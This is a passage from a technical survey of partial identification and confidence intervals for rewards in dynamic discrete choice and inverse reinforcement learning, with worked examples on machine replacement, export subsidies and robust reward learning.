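With X states and d independent equality restrictions, the dimension is at most X − d. Inequalities such as the sign assumptions can make the set smaller but do not lower its dimension. An analyst can also reduce the dimension by changing only a few payoffs. If the policy alters three entries of a reward function with 100 states, the set of predictions has at most three dimensions.

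Most policy questions concern a single number, such as average welfare. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the sharp identified set for such a number is an interval when the number depends continuously on payoffs and new choice probabilities. The upper end is the largest value the number can take over all payoffs and new choice probabilities that satisfy the equations above, and the lower end is the smallest. Computing these ends is harder than solving the linear programs that bound a single reward, because the constraints are linear in the payoffs but not in the new choice probabilities. Standard software can still do it with many states, especially if the analyst supplies derivatives.

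They illustrate the intervals with a simulated firm that can enter or leave a market and a subsidy that covers 20% of its entry cost. The subsidy's true effect is to lower the long-run share of time the firm is active by 6.4 percentage points. It encourages entry, but it also makes leaving less costly because the firm can return cheaply. If the analyst knows the firm's variable profits, sets the payoff of staying out to zero, and assumes only that fixed and entry costs are not negative, the effect is between −12.4 points and zero. Also assuming that profits rise with demand, that entry costs at least one period's profit, and that entry pays off in the long run narrows the range to between −12.4 and −3.4 points. Under these assumptions, a scrap value of zero no longer fits the data.

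The last assumption is that the scrap value is the same in every state. This reduces the set of payoffs from two dimensions to one, but the interval for the effect only shrinks to between −12.4 and −4.2. A restriction that excludes nearly all the payoffs in a set may still leave the most extreme ones.

### Confidence intervals for predictions

If replacement payoffs are equal, the prediction of 0.592 for the improved machine is a smooth function of the two observed replacement rates. With 500 decisions in each state, the delta method gives it a standard error of 0.023 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 0.64. But inequality assumptions create kinks, where the ordinary bootstrap can fail.

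Kalouptsidi and colleagues therefore invert a test, and aim to cover the true value of the prediction rather than the whole identified set. To test a candidate value, they search the payoffs that satisfy the assumptions and would produce that value after the change, and find those that come closest to satisfying the estimated equations Mπ = b. The test statistic is the squared distance between the two sides of the equations at these payoffs, multiplied by the sample size. They compute the critical value from many smaller subsamples, after an adjustment that makes the candidate value fit the full sample exactly.

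The resulting confidence set is uniformly valid in large samples under conditions that keep every estimated probability away from zero and one. The payoffs that produce a given prediction need not form a convex set, although nonconvexity would be a problem for many other methods. The general methods described earlier for one function of many parameters also apply in principle, but they would require a search over 270 unknowns even for John Rust's bus engine model, which has 90 states and two actions.

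Finding payoffs that produce an exact candidate prediction is slow, so Kalouptsidi and colleagues instead allow a small violation of the estimated equations, compute the widest interval of predictions it permits, and repeat this for larger violations. The nested intervals show approximately how large a violation each candidate requires. Where the grid of violations is coarse, they round the test statistic down and the critical value up, which can only enlarge the confidence set.

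They report that the confidence sets were tight and had correct coverage in simulations of the entry model, including versions with many states. For N independent firms, they recommend subsamples of size N^(2/3). Subsamples of size N/4 also worked in the simulations, but the theorem does not cover them because it requires the subsample's share of the data to shrink to zero as N grows.

### Which export subsidy works best?

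In 2007, Das, Roberts and Tybout compared three export subsidies and found that subsidising export revenue generated the most exports per peso, followed by subsidising the fixed costs of exporting and then the cost of starting to export. Their model set the scrap value to zero and assumed that fixed and entry costs are the same in all states. Kalouptsidi and colleagues reanalyse the same data, which cover 64 Colombian producers of knitted fabric between 1981 and 1991, under the weaker assumptions from the entry example. The table gives the estimated export revenue gained per peso of subsidy, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

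| Subsidy | Costs not negative | Also profit and entry-cost assumptions | Also constant scrap values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of export revenue | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) | 15.13 (13.54 to 18.02) |
| 28% of fixed costs | 11.63 to 17.12 (10.96 to 19.14) | 11.73 to 13.34 (10.97 to 14.66) | 11.92 to 12.61 (11.01 to 13.67) |
| 25% of entry costs | 6.06 to 13.19 (4.91 to 14.04) | 7.86 to 12.87 (5.73 to 13.98) | 8.88 to 9.36 (4.96 to 13.58) |

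The figure for the revenue subsidy is the same in every column because the data include export revenues, so the subsidy adds a known amount to payoffs. The other two subsidies depend on unknown costs. If the analyst assumes only that costs are not negative, the fixed-cost subsidy could do better or worse than the revenue subsidy, so the best subsidy is unclear. Adding the profit and entry-cost assumptions puts the revenue subsidy first, but entry subsidies could still outperform fixed-cost subsidies. Only the assumption that scrap values are constant reproduces the full ranking.

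Scrap values affect which firms stop exporting. If firms receive more for leaving when their export revenue is low, an entry subsidy leads weak exporters to enter and leave while strong ones stay, which raises exports per peso of subsidy. Assuming constant scrap values rules this out. The ranking of the two cost subsidies therefore depends on an assumption about scrap values, which are not in the data.

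Sampling error makes the ranking even less certain. Assuming constant scrap values shrinks the estimated interval for the entry subsidy from a width of 5.01 to 0.48 but does not shorten its confidence interval. Even under all the assumptions, the confidence intervals of the two cost subsidies overlap across most of the shorter interval. This overlap alone does not show that the subsidies are equally effective, because their estimation errors may be correlated. A confidence interval for the difference between their effects would compare them more directly.

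### When people have different preferences

In the methods above, all agents have the same payoffs, or belong to a few types that the analyst can tell apart. Scheid and colleagues instead let preferences vary across people and ask what those people would choose from a new menu. They assume that each type of preference has a known choice rule, such as softmax, but leave the distribution of types unrestricted.

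In a standard example, commuters take the car or a blue bus equally often, and the city adds a red bus that is otherwise identical to the blue one. A softmax model with a single type of commuter predicts that the car's share falls from one half to one third, though one would expect the two buses mostly to share the old bus passengers. Suppose the analyst knows that everyone likes the two buses equally, but lets people differ in how much they like cars. Someone who used to drive with probability s now drives with probability s/(2 − s), and s must average 0.5 across people to match the car's original share. The car's new share is one third if everyone has s = 0.5, and it approaches one half if half the people nearly always drive and the others almost never do. The identified set for the new share therefore runs from one third to one half.

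Each end of the interval is the optimal value of a linear program, because the predicted and observed shares are both averages over the unknown distribution of types. The program has infinitely many unknowns, one for each possible type, but the data impose only finitely many restrictions. Scheid and colleagues prove that with r restrictions, every value in the interval comes from some distribution with at most r + 2 types. Choosing a grid of types in advance can make the interval too short. In the bus example, allowing s to be only 0.1 or 0.9 would lower the upper end from 0.5 to 0.435.

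The conditions that Scheid and colleagues give for normal approximations involve the dual problem, which is to find the best bounds that are linear in the observed shares. In the bus example, the upper bound is the straight line that lies above the curve s/(2 − s) for every s between 0 and 1 and is as low as possible at the observed car share q. For any q strictly between 0 and 1, the best line is s itself, so the upper end equals q, and its estimate is as close to normal as an ordinary sample share. The conditions require strong duality, meaning that the best dual bound equals the true end of the interval, and a dual solution that is unique and does not change near the truth. Under these conditions, Scheid and colleagues also obtain a consistent estimate of the variance.

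When the program is hard to solve, a proposed algorithm checks whether some distribution of types can produce both the observed choices and a candidate prediction. Its convergence guarantee is local and depends on the starting point, so a failed search doesn't prove the candidate is impossible.

### Planning for the worst reward

An analyst who has to act needs one answer, and most reward-learning methods get it by picking some reward that fits and treating it as the true one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, object that this gives no indication of how wrong the answer may be. They define a loss L(r, x) for giving the answer x when the true reward is r, and choose the x that minimises

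max L(r, x) over all rewards r in the feasible set.

They call the smallest achievable value of this maximum the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If the answer is a number and the loss is the absolute error, the best choice is the midpoint of the identified interval, and the uninformativeness is half its width. For the improved machine under the sign assumptions, the analyst would predict a replacement probability of 0.73, with an error of at most 0.23. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the data could double the largest error.

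The Rob-ReL algorithm estimates the difference in return between two given policies under an agent's unknown reward. It can combine demonstrations from agents whose return is at most t below optimal with the agent's stated preferences between trajectories or policies. Rob-ReL first estimates how often each policy visits each state and action, and explores the demonstrators' environments to learn their transition probabilities. It then finds the smallest and largest differences in return over the estimated feasible set of rewards, and outputs their midpoint and half the distance between them.

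Both searches are convex problems. The two policies are fixed, so the difference in their earnings is linear in the reward. The condition on a demonstrator is convex because the best achievable earnings are a maximum of linear functions. Predicting how the machine's owner would respond to a new wear rate is harder, because her policy changes with the reward. Rob-ReL solves both convex problems by alternating small changes to the reward with changes to the penalties for violating each condition.

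With probability at least 1 − δ, the error of the returned midpoint is at most the true uninformativeness plus ε, and the reported uninformativeness is within ε of the true one. The midpoint plus or minus the reported uninformativeness and 2ε is therefore a finite-sample confidence interval for the actual difference in earnings. Each policy that the analyst has to estimate needs a number of trajectories of order

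SAH⁵ log(1/δ)/(ε²ξ²),

up to logarithmic factors, and exploring each demonstrator's environment takes more, with S + log(1/δ) in place of log(1/δ).

In this formula, ξ is a margin by which some reward must satisfy every condition. No reward can make a demonstrator better than optimal, so each demonstrator's allowance t must be at least ξ. The guarantee therefore does not cover exactly optimal experts, for whom t is zero, and it becomes harder to obtain for nearly optimal ones. An analyst could give an optimal expert a small allowance, but would then be bounding the prediction over an outer set.

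Lazzati and Metelli try Rob-ReL on a small simulated road with three lanes, where an agent called Alice assigns values to three kinds of object. The task is to estimate how much more reward she would get from always steering right than from always steering left. The true difference is 0.39. With six randomly generated pieces of feedback, the possible values range from −0.62 to 1.02, so the algorithm returns the midpoint, 0.20, with a largest possible error of 0.82. This estimate is 0.19 from the true difference, but the range includes zero, so the feedback does not establish which policy Alice prefers. The experiment used exact policies and transition probabilities, so it illustrates the robust choice but does not test the sample sizes. With 12 states, three actions and five periods, the formula above gives more than a billion trajectories when ε and ξ are both 0.1, even before constants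 and logarithms.

### Regret and partial rankings

When the answer is a policy for a new environment, Lazzati and Metelli's loss is the best achievable earnings minus what the chosen policy earns. Decision theorists call this regret, so the robust choice minimises the largest regret. Suppose one reward gives three actions payoffs of 1, 0 and 0, and another gives them 0.9, 1 and 0. The two rewards have different optimal actions, so under the earlier all-or-nothing standard of Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues the ambiguity is harmful. But the first action never loses more than 0.1. Taking it with probability 10/11 and the second action otherwise lowers the largest expected loss to 0.09. (The paper suggests mixing the two equally, but that would lose 0.5 under the first reward.)

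Minimising the largest regret and maximising the lowest payoff can lead to different decisions. Suppose the owner's machine is new and she can buy the lower wear rate for a one-off price of 2.8, in units of reward. If replacing a worn machine costs between 0 and 0.5 more than replacing a new one, the improvement is worth between 2.45 and 3.24 to her. Buying could leave her 0.35 worse off, and declining could mean missing a net gain of 0.44. An adviser who minimises the largest regret therefore recommends buying, while one who maximises the lowest payoff recommends declining, because declining never leaves her worse off than she is now.

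Econometricians have used both criteria. Canen and Song (2021), in *Counterfactual Analysis Under Partial Identification Using Locally Robust Refinement*, mention that Song uses minimax regret to choose a point in an identified interval, and that Aryal and Kim study reserve prices for a seller who dislikes ambiguity. Song's criterion also accounts for sampling error, whereas Lazzati and Metelli define the robust choice for a known feasible set and then bound the extra loss from estimating that set.

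Canen and Song keep only part of the identified set. They focus mainly on games with several equilibria, where the analyst doesn't know which one the players will choose. They keep the parameter values whose predictions change least when the rule for selecting an equilibrium changes slightly. This often gives a much smaller set, but they stress that its size does not measure how informative the data are. The true parameters may be among those they drop, so the remaining predictions are more stable but not more likely to be correct.

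The analyst can also leave options unranked when the data do not show which is better. Kasy (2016), in *Partial Identification, Distributional Preferences, and the Welfare Ranking of Policies*, shows that partially identified treatment effects lead to a partial ranking of policies, which leaves some pairs unordered. For the machine's owner, buying the improvement is better than declining at any price below 2.45 and worse at any price above 3.24. Between these prices, the ranking depends on which reward is hers. If the analyst can establish that replacement costs are equal, the improvement is worth exactly 2.45, and the two options can be ranked at every other price. Kasy shows that the ranking of policies also depends on which policies are feasible and how much weight the policymaker gives to different people. He applies the approach to the Project STAR experiment on class sizes.

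## Which confidence statements about rewards already exist in inverse reinforcement learning?

Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an analyst needs only an ordinary confidence interval for them. With two states and two actions, she can compute one with the delta method. But if the state is a patient's medical history, she has to learn the choice probabilities with a flexible machine-learning method, and the errors of such methods usually shrink more slowly than 1/√n. van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, construct intervals that are still valid in this case, assuming the softmax model and a known discount factor.

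### The log of the policy as a stand-in reward

Reward A in the first machine table is the log of the owner's choice probabilities. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that this reward, though it may not be her true one, is enough to compare two policies in the environment where she was observed.

Every other reward that fits differs from the log policy by V(s) − βE[V(s′)|s,a] for some V. When we add up these differences along a path with discounting, the expected value subtracted in one period cancels the value added in the next, leaving only V at the starting state. Switching from one of these rewards to another therefore changes every policy's value by the same amount, so differences between policies stay the same.

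If the owner starts with a new machine, replacing every worn machine is worth −2.88 under Reward A, and never replacing is worth −5.86. Under Reward B, the two plans are worth 7.12 and 4.14. The difference is 2.98 under both rewards.

The result does not hold in another environment. If the wear rate falls to 0.25, the difference between the same two plans is 2.99 under Reward A and 5.28 under Reward B. Van der Laan and colleagues warn that the same problem arises when policies are evaluated with a different discount factor.

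They also cover the case where an action becomes unavailable and the agent adjusts her plan. The gain in value is again identified, but it includes only rewards, not the private shocks. If the owner may no longer replace new machines, her expected discounted reward rises by 1.05. With the shocks included, she is worse off by 0.57, because on rare occasions she has a good private reason to replace a new machine.

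### Removing the bias of a learned policy

Flexible methods smooth the data, and this smoothing can bias the plug-in value by more than its sampling error.

The correction comes from the influence function, which measures how much a single trajectory moves the target to a first approximation. Let ψ be the value of a fixed policy π when the reward is ln p(a|s), and let V and Q be the value functions of π under that reward. For a trajectory of T periods starting in s₀, the influence function is

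V(s₀) − ψ + (1/T) Σ w(s) { [π(a|s)/p(a|s) − 1] + [π(a|s)/p(a|s)] [ln p(a|s) + βV(s′) − Q(s,a)] },

where w(s) compares how often π visits s, in discounted terms, with how often the log does. The first part in braces corrects errors in the estimated policy. The second corrects errors in the estimated transitions by comparing what followed each action with what Q predicted. The debiased estimator averages everything after ψ over the trajectories, with estimates in place of the unknown functions, and adds the result to the plug-in value.

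Suppose smoothing gives a probability of 0.45 for replacing a worn machine when the true probability is 0.5. The log probability is then too low by 0.105. For a policy that always replaces worn machines, the first correction averages 0.5/0.45 − 1 = 0.111 per visit, so the remaining error is 0.006. If the analyst instead uses plain frequencies from the same data, both corrections average exactly zero. The method is therefore useful mainly in problems too large to estimate probabilities from plain frequencies.

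The remaining errors are products of two estimation errors, such as the error in the log policy times the error in the weights. These products must shrink faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of trajectories. The square of the log policy's error also remains, so that error must shrink faster than n^(−1/4). With 10,000 trajectories, these limits are 0.01 and 0.1, so the learned policy's error can be ten times that of an ordinary estimate. The analyst must also fit the unknown functions on different trajectories from those she averages over, which she can do by splitting the data and rotating which part she averages over.

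Under these conditions the estimator is approximately normal, so the usual 95% interval applies. Without further assumptions, no regular estimator has a smaller variance in large samples. The interval is for a single number, and its coverage approaches 95% as the sample grows. Van der Laan and colleagues do not claim uniform validity.

They also assume that every action has at least some fixed probability in every state, which rules out experts who always choose the same action in a given state. A similar assumption about next states fails even in the machine example, because replacing the machine never leads to a worn machine. The delta method still works in such a small problem. With 500 decisions in each state and known transitions, the difference of 2.98 between the two plans has a standard error of 0.51 and a confidence interval from 1.98 to 3.99.

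### How often the intervals cover

van der Laan and colleagues test the intervals in a simulated problem with two continuous state variables and four actions. Each row of the table summarises 300 simulated data sets.

| Target | Trajectories | Bias of plug-in estimate | Bias after correction | Coverage of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a fixed policy | 2,500 | 0.046 | 0.036 | 93.7% |
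| Value of a fixed policy | 5,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 91.3% |
| Value of a fixed policy | 10,000 | 0.082 | 0.014 | 97.0% |
| Value after the agent re-optimises | 2,500 | 0.115 | −0.028 | 90.0% |
| Value after the agent re-optimises | 5,000 | 0.083 | −0.013 | 91.3% |
| Value after the agent re-optimises | 10,000 | 0.064 | −0.009 | 94.3% |

With 300 data sets, a method with true coverage of 95% would usually have observed coverage between 92.5% and 97.5%. Three of the six figures are below that range, all with 5,000 trajectories or fewer. The correction still matters a great deal, because at 10,000 trajectories the plug-in estimates have standard deviations of 0.048 and 0.029. By a normal approximation, intervals of the usual width around them would cover about 60% and 40% of the time.

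They also reanalyse two older studies. One uses 731 episodes of acute illness from a 1987 American survey, in which employed people decided each day whether to work and whether to see a doctor. At a discount factor of 0.90, preventing doctor visits during the first three days would reduce the expected discounted number of visits by 0.225 (interval 0.198 to 0.251). The other study follows the contraceptive choices of 2,104 couples. Removing sterilisation as an option would change expected discounted births by −0.006 (interval −0.018 to 0.006). According to van der Laan and colleagues, most affected couples would switch to temporary contraception.

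In both studies the restricted policy has a higher value than the original one. This does not mean that people would be better off with fewer options, for the same reason as in the example of the owner who is not allowed to replace new machines.

### When the target is not identified

Van der Laan and colleagues add a normalisation instead of computing bounds for targets that depend on which reward is true, such as the reward itself or the value of a policy in a new environment. The analyst chooses a reference policy and fixes the average reward under it in every state, for example by setting the reward of one action to zero. Exactly one reward then fits, and they also derive its influence function.

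If the reference policy always replaces the machine and its reward is zero, their formula gives 2.921 for keeping a new machine, as in the earlier table of assumptions. With 500 decisions in each state, the 95% interval is [2.51, 3.33]. If the analyst instead fixes the plain average of the two actions' rewards at zero in each state, another normalisation that they allow, the reward for keeping a new machine is 1.247, with an interval of [1.07, 1.43]. The two intervals do not overlap, although each is valid for its own normalised reward. Neither is informative about the owner's actual reward unless its normalisation is true.

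The discount factor has a similar effect in the illness data. van der Laan and colleagues set the reward for working without seeing a doctor to zero. With a discount factor of 0.90, the estimated reward for staying at home without seeing a doctor on the first day of an illness is 0.18, with an interval from −0.08 to 0.43. With a discount factor of 0.99, it is 0.86, with an interval from 0.35 to 1.37.

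### A region for the whole set in games

Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, construct a region for an identified set. They study two players with opposed interests who each follow a softmax rule. The rule has a temperature τ, and a higher temperature makes choices more random. For each player, the expected payoff of an action minus that of a reference action equals τ times the log of the ratio of their probabilities. If payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with weights θ, these conditions form a linear system

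Xθ = τy,

where X depends on the features and the choice probabilities, and y contains the log ratios.

Multiplying the weights θ and the temperature τ by the same positive number doesn't change how the model predicts players will behave, so we cannot tell from observed play whether players are careful with little at stake or careless with much at stake. Virk and colleagues therefore fix the length of θ at a known number C. Then θ and τ are identified if and only if the columns of X are linearly independent and at least one player does not choose uniformly at random.

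The first condition is hard to satisfy. If each player has ten actions, there are 18 equations, while an unrestricted payoff matrix has 100 entries. Without a restrictive list of features, many pairs (θ, τ) satisfy the equations. The region then consists of all pairs for which θ has length C and the squared length of X̂θ − τŷ is at most a cutoff, with X̂ and ŷ computed from observed frequencies. This is a criterion-function region, as in Chernozhukov, Hong and Tamer's method.

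For a pair in the identified set, Xθ = τy, so the residual equals

(X̂ − X)θ − τ(ŷ − y).

Its length is at most C times the error in X̂ plus τ times the error in ŷ. Virk and colleagues bound both errors with a concentration inequality and use these bounds to choose the cutoff. Once the bounds apply, the region contains the whole identified set with probability at least 1 − δ. This level is conservative because the argument adds the two errors as if they always reinforced each other, although both come from the same frequencies and may partly cancel. Subsampling could give a smaller cutoff, but the guarantee would then hold only in large samples.

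To set the cutoff, the analyst needs a lower limit on the probability of every action and an upper limit on the temperature. Virk and colleagues state the upper limit only for the true temperature, but their argument requires it for every pair in the set, and some of those pairs can have higher temperatures. Such a limit follows from the equations, because no pair that fits them can have a temperature above C‖X‖/‖y‖, where ‖X‖ is the most that X can stretch a vector of length one. The analyst would have to allow for the error in estimating that ratio.

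The experiments measure estimation error and do not report coverage. With 10,000 observed rounds, the average error in θ, which has length one, is 0.124 when the method estimates the temperature. When the analyst fixes the temperature instead, the error is 0.140 at the true value of 2, 0.503 at 1, and 1.045 at 4. The last two errors mostly reflect scale, since halving or doubling the temperature halves or doubles the estimated weights. The main experiments use few enough features for the parameters to be identified, so they do not test the confidence region where it is most needed, which is when the parameters are not identified.

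### An ellipsoid for the true reward

In the earlier example, watching the same owner run a second machine with a different wear rate identified her reward up to a constant. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how an analyst who can choose environments should pick the next one to observe. They assume a softmax expert with a known temperature and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

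Their method tracks how sensitive the expert's policy is to each direction of change in the weights. Adding up this sensitivity over the environments observed in k rounds gives an information matrix M_k. If θ is the true vector of weights and θ_k its estimate, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

(θ_k − θ)ᵀ M_k (θ_k − θ) ≤ c_k

in every round after a warm-up period. The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around θ_k, which is narrow in directions the data have revealed well. In the next round, the analyst observes the environment that adds most information where the ellipsoid is wide.

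Villin and colleagues state the result for the single true parameter. However, M_k is zero in directions that none of the environments can reveal, so the ellipsoid is unbounded in those directions. Whenever it contains the true weights, it also contains all other weights that lead to the same behaviour in every available environment, so point coverage and set coverage are the same here.

The level is very conservative. Suppose there are five identifiable weights, the temperature is one, the transitions are deterministic and the analyst sees one trajectory in each of 100 rounds. For δ = 0.05, the formula gives c_k = 2,064. The usual normal approximation would give 11.1, so the ellipsoid is nearly 14 times as wide in every direction. Part of the difference arises because the formula's guarantee is stronger. It holds in all rounds after the warm-up at once, even if the analyst chooses environments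 as she goes.

The warm-up is a bigger obstacle. If each trajectory in this example has ten steps and the features have length at most one, the warm-up must last more than 900,000 rounds. Its exact length depends on the unknown weights, as do M_k and c_k, so the analyst cannot compute the ellipsoid as stated. Villin and colleagues can compute a looser limit on the warm-up, but in their experiments they set it to a third of the budget.

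Those experiments use about 100 trajectories and measure how well a policy trained on the learned reward performs. In a set of 100 random mazes, choosing environments actively with no warm-up did as well with 20 trajectories as taking the mazes in turn did with 100. So the selection rule is useful long before the guarantee applies. The main results do not include how often an ellipsoid contained the true weights.

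### Error rates for entropy-regularised rewards

The proof behind the ellipsoid builds on *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026). They estimate the weights by minimising a loss, the gap between the best achievable value, including the entropy bonus, and the reward in the demonstrations. This loss is in effect Lazzati and colleagues' compatibility score with entropy added. They prove that its excess over its minimum shrinks as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations, while earlier bounds shrank as 1/√n. Halving the bound therefore takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many.

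The squared error in the weights, measured with the information matrix, also shrinks as 1/n, so the error shrinks as 1/√n, the usual rate for a fixed number of parameters. No estimator can improve on this rate when the transitions are deterministic and the reward has the assumed form.

The bound contains an unspecified constant and quantities that depend on the unknown weights, so it does not give a usable region. A usable interval does follow from a classical result that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour recall. Under standard conditions, √n times the error in the weights is approximately normal with covariance

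M⁻¹GM⁻¹,

where M is the information matrix for one trajectory and G is the covariance of the total features across trajectories. If the analyst knows the transitions, she can compute M at the estimated weights and estimate G from the demonstrations. She can then build an ordinary interval for any single weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour do not build one themselves.

M must be invertible, so the features must rule out potential shaping. If the assumed form of the reward is wrong, the interval covers the best-fitting weights, a pseudo-true value like the one in Andrews and Kwon's work. Random transitions can widen the interval because they make the total features vary by chance from one demonstration to the next. Maximum likelihood would probably avoid this extra noise, but with random transitions its objective is generally not convex, so the best weights may be hard to find.

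Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the policy from one long log by penalised maximum likelihood. From the rewards that fit, they then pick the canonical least-squares reward, the one whose square has the smallest average over the states and actions in the log. They do not restrict rewards to a few features.

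For the machine owner, the canonical reward is 0.19 for keeping a new machine, −1.82 for replacing it, −0.17 for keeping a worn one and 0.19 for replacing it. Under this reward, she is better off by 0.40 with a worn machine than with a new one. The canonical reward is unique and convenient, but an interval around it would be no more informative about her actual payoffs than an interval based on an arbitrary normalisation.

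The error in the canonical reward depends on how smoothly the expert's action values vary with the state. If the log has length N and the state has d continuous dimensions, the squared error shrinks as N^(−2b/(2b + d)), up to logarithmic factors, where b is the smoothness (roughly the number of derivatives). With d = 2 and b = 2, halving the error requires about eight times as much data. Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent for a related problem, in which the function V that shapes the reward is fixed in advance. They also construct an estimator for unknown transitions and prove a finite-sample bound on its error.

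Their bounds describe the average error over the whole reward function and omit the constants an interval would need. The rates still matter for debiased intervals, which require the error in the log policy to shrink faster than n to the power −1/4. A rate of this kind is fast enough when b, the smoothness of the action values, is greater than d/2, where d is the number of continuous state variables. With two state variables, the smoothness must be above one, and with ten it must be above five, which is hard to justify for most real decisions.
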